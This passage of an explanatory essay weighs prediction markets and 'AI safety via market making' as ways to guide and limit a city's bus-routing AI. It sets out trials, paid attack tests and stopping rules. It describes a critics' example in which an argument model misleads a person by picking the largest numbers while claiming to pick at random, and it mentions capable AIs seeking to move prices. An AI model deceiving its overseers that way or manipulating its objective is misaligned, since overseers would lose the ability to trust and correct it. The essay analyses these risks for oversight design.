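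Accurate forecasts still don't show that the prices can choose between actions, because the council's reasons for its decisions affect the ratings as well. The city could take 800 of the route changes, rank them by the gain that the conditional prices imply, and divide the list in half. In each half, a coin toss decides which changes go ahead. If ratings differ between neighbourhoods with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 200 changes go ahead in each half while 200 don't, the standard error of the measured effect in each half is

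0.10 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.01

and the standard error of the difference between the halves is about 0.014. The city would then have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.04. If the changes that traders favoured turn out to help no more than the others, the prices are useless for this purpose, however accurate they looked in the dry run. The routes should be well apart, because a new bus in one neighbourhood can relieve crowding in the next, and Optimism had trouble with spillovers of this kind.

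Eight hundred changes is a lot, and the city would need 16 times as many to detect a difference as small as 0.01 with the same reliability. It may only be able to learn whether prices help with large choices.

The city should also pay people to attack the markets. It could choose 100 of them at random, give a team of testers $50,000 to trade in them, and offer a bonus for each decision they reverse. The other markets show roughly how often decisions change without an attack. If the testers reverse 20 decisions, each has cost them $2,500, and the AI shouldn't use such a market for any decision worth more than that to an outsider. The vehicle manufacturer hoping for night buses, for example, stood to gain $400,000. The testers should also try to submit fake rating forms and to hand out free tickets just before residents fill in the forms. Real attackers may be more inventive than the testers,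 and they have a reason to wait until the AI starts to act on the price, so the city would have to repeat the test each time it gave the AI more power.

Even a price that nobody can distort may forecast the wrong number. To check, the city could ask a random sample of 1,000 people for the same rating, and follow up those who don't reply. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, the sample average is accurate to within about 0.015. Suppose the sample averages 0.57 and the returned forms average 0.62. Traders may have predicted the forms perfectly, but the forms overrepresent contented people. The survey can also include commuters from the next town, who don't get a form, and ask people directly whether they want a change that the prices support. A disagreement between the survey and the prices doesn't prove the prices wrong, since residents may not have thought about the noise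 or the cost, but somebody should investigate it.

The city needs to decide before the trial what will end it. These limits are only examples.

| Check | The city stops the trial if |
|---|---|
| 200 settled contracts | the market's typical error is no smaller than that of repeating the last rating |
| Randomised route changes | ratings are more than 0.03 lower where changes went ahead |
| Paid testers | they can reverse a decision for less than an outsider would gain from it |
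| Representative survey | its average differs from that of the forms by more than 0.03 |
| Safety records | any change made because of a price has delayed a brake repair or cut off a hospital |

The person who can stop the trial shouldn't work for the people who run the market. The city should also fix the length of the trial in advance. Launch delays pushed the start of Optimism's contest to mid-March, and it had to finish when the governance season ended. That left 84 days to measure a grant's effects, and Optimism now wants longer evaluations. An open-ended trial can give a market too many chances to pass by luck. If the city checked for success every month, using a test that gives a false positive 5 percent of the time, a worthless market could have up to a 46 percent chance of passing at least once in a year.

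### Asking a jury, or predicting a persuaded person

The trial may show that another signal works better than market prices. Surveys record what people want but give respondents no reason to study the question. An expert panel can study it, but can't do so a thousand times a week.

Buterin's "distilled human judgement", which he set out in 2025, tries to make a small amount of careful human thought go further. A jury answers a few questions out of a large number, and competing AIs submit answers to all of them without knowing which ones the jury will see. The AI that best matches the jury, or a weighted mixture of several AIs, then supplies the answers to the rest. In Deep Funding, a scheme that uses this method to divide money among open-source software projects, jurors compare projects in pairs. If a juror thinks that the second is *e^c* times as valuable as the first, an AI that has given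 them scores of *x*₁ and *x*₂ gets a penalty of

(*x*₂ − *x*₁ − *c*)²

Suppose a juror thinks the hospital route is worth three times as much as the stadium route, so *c* is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. An AI whose scores imply a ratio of two gets a penalty of 0.16. An AI whose scores imply a ratio of four gets a penalty of only 0.08, because four is closer to three than two is on a logarithmic scale.

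The city would need no liquidity for this, and nobody could make money by wrecking the buses. The jury looks at a question whether or not the city acts on the answer, so refunds can't keep a false forecast from being checked. But the AIs learn to predict the jury's opinion, including its mistakes, whereas a trader on the December contract profits by knowing better than the jury. The jury can also easily miss rare errors. If an AI gives a disastrous answer to 10 questions in 1,000 and the jury checks 50 at random, it has about a 60 percent chance of seeing none of them.

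Evan Hubinger's "AI safety via market making" (2020) describes a market without money, in which the price predicts what a person will conclude after hearing the arguments. One AI model, the market maker, estimates the probability that the person will end up in favour of night buses, for example 70 percent. A second model looks for the argument that will change this estimate the most, and its reward is the size of the change. An argument about noise might lower the estimate to 40 percent, and the point that electric buses are quiet might then raise it to 60. This continues until no argument changes the estimate. Training rewards the market maker for matching the person's final view, so it should learn to take the arguments into account in advance and start at 60 percent.

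The method doesn't wait for a rating in December, and it can deal with plans that nobody will ever try. Critics reply that a person who has stopped changing their mind may still be wrong. In one of their examples, someone wants the total of 100 numbers and can't read them all. The second model reports that it picked two numbers at random and got 20 and 30, so the total must be around 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest, and the total is about 1,000. Defenders answer that another argument could expose the trick, leaving the model little to gain from it. This works if that argument is short enough for the person to follow.

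They also disagree about how far the method can extend a person's abilities. Suppose the person can add only two numbers at a time. If they trust the market maker's totals for the first 50 numbers and the last 50, they can check the total for all 100, and they can check each half the same way, down to single numbers. But a model's argument could be circular, with a false claim that 2 + 5 = 8 supporting a false claim that 8 − 5 = 2, and the reverse. Arithmetic has an obvious order from small sums to large ones, which rules this out. Nobody has found such an order for questions like whether a city should build a tram.

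Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version with 16 language models. In each test, one copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and a second copy argued for whatever would change that probability most. The exchange ended after ten answers, or once the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first answer to the final one.

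| Test | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | 1.2 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | 1.8 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | 10.0 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and test, but results varied widely between models. Most of Llama's average gain on TruthfulQA came from one model, which improved by 17 points, and OpenAI's two open-weight models got worse on four tests out of five. Medium-sized models generally gained the most. Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8 percent higher than with debate, a method in which two AIs argue opposite sides.

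The gains are modest, and some of them may come from having several attempts at the question. The stopping rule is loose, since probabilities of 0.42, 0.52 and 0.60 count as settled although the answer has changed from no to yes. No person took part, so the experiment didn't test the central idea of predicting a human's conclusion. Every question had a known right answer. Gho and colleagues also didn't test models that set out to deceive, which is the most important test for the bus AI.

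### Advice, limits and sole control

How much evidence the city needs depends on how it uses the price. In the mildest case, as in the Velora proposal, planners see the price but decide for themselves. Even this use requires at least the dry run and the comparison with simple forecasts. The city should also check that seeing the price improves planners' decisions, because an exact-looking figure can persuade them to ignore what they know. It could show them the price for a random half of 400 decisions and compare the later ratings of the two halves. The price isn't worth paying for if planners do no better with it.

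At the next level, the AI acts on the price on its own, within limits that people set. It might be allowed to change any route that costs less than $50,000 and that the city can restore within a month, but not brake maintenance or hospital access. MetaDAO is roughly at this level, since its key-holders can cancel a proposal. The city would need the randomised trial to show that following the price improves ratings. It would also need testers to mount attacks with as much money as the decisions are worth to outsiders. Finally, it would have to test the limits, for instance by ordering the AI to reverse a popular change and timing the reversal. Optimism suggests using markets for decisions where rewards for accuracy would bring out hidden information, and councils for decisions that depend on a lot of background knowledge. The city could sensibly draw its limits the same way.

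Finally, the price could be the AI's only objective. Blockworks' *ordr.trade Token Transparency Filing* describes a small exchange on Solana that uses markets to make all decisions about its software and treasury, and has no plans to change this. But those markets only choose among proposals. The city would need evidence that the price remains a good guide to actions unlike any in the trial, even when a capable AI is looking for ways to move the price.

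Trials are very unlikely to provide that evidence. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions end in disaster, the city would have to observe about 30,000 independent decisions without a disaster, and those decisions would have to resemble future ones. MetaDAO had made 62 decisions by early 2025. The city would also have to restart the count whenever it installed a more capable AI.
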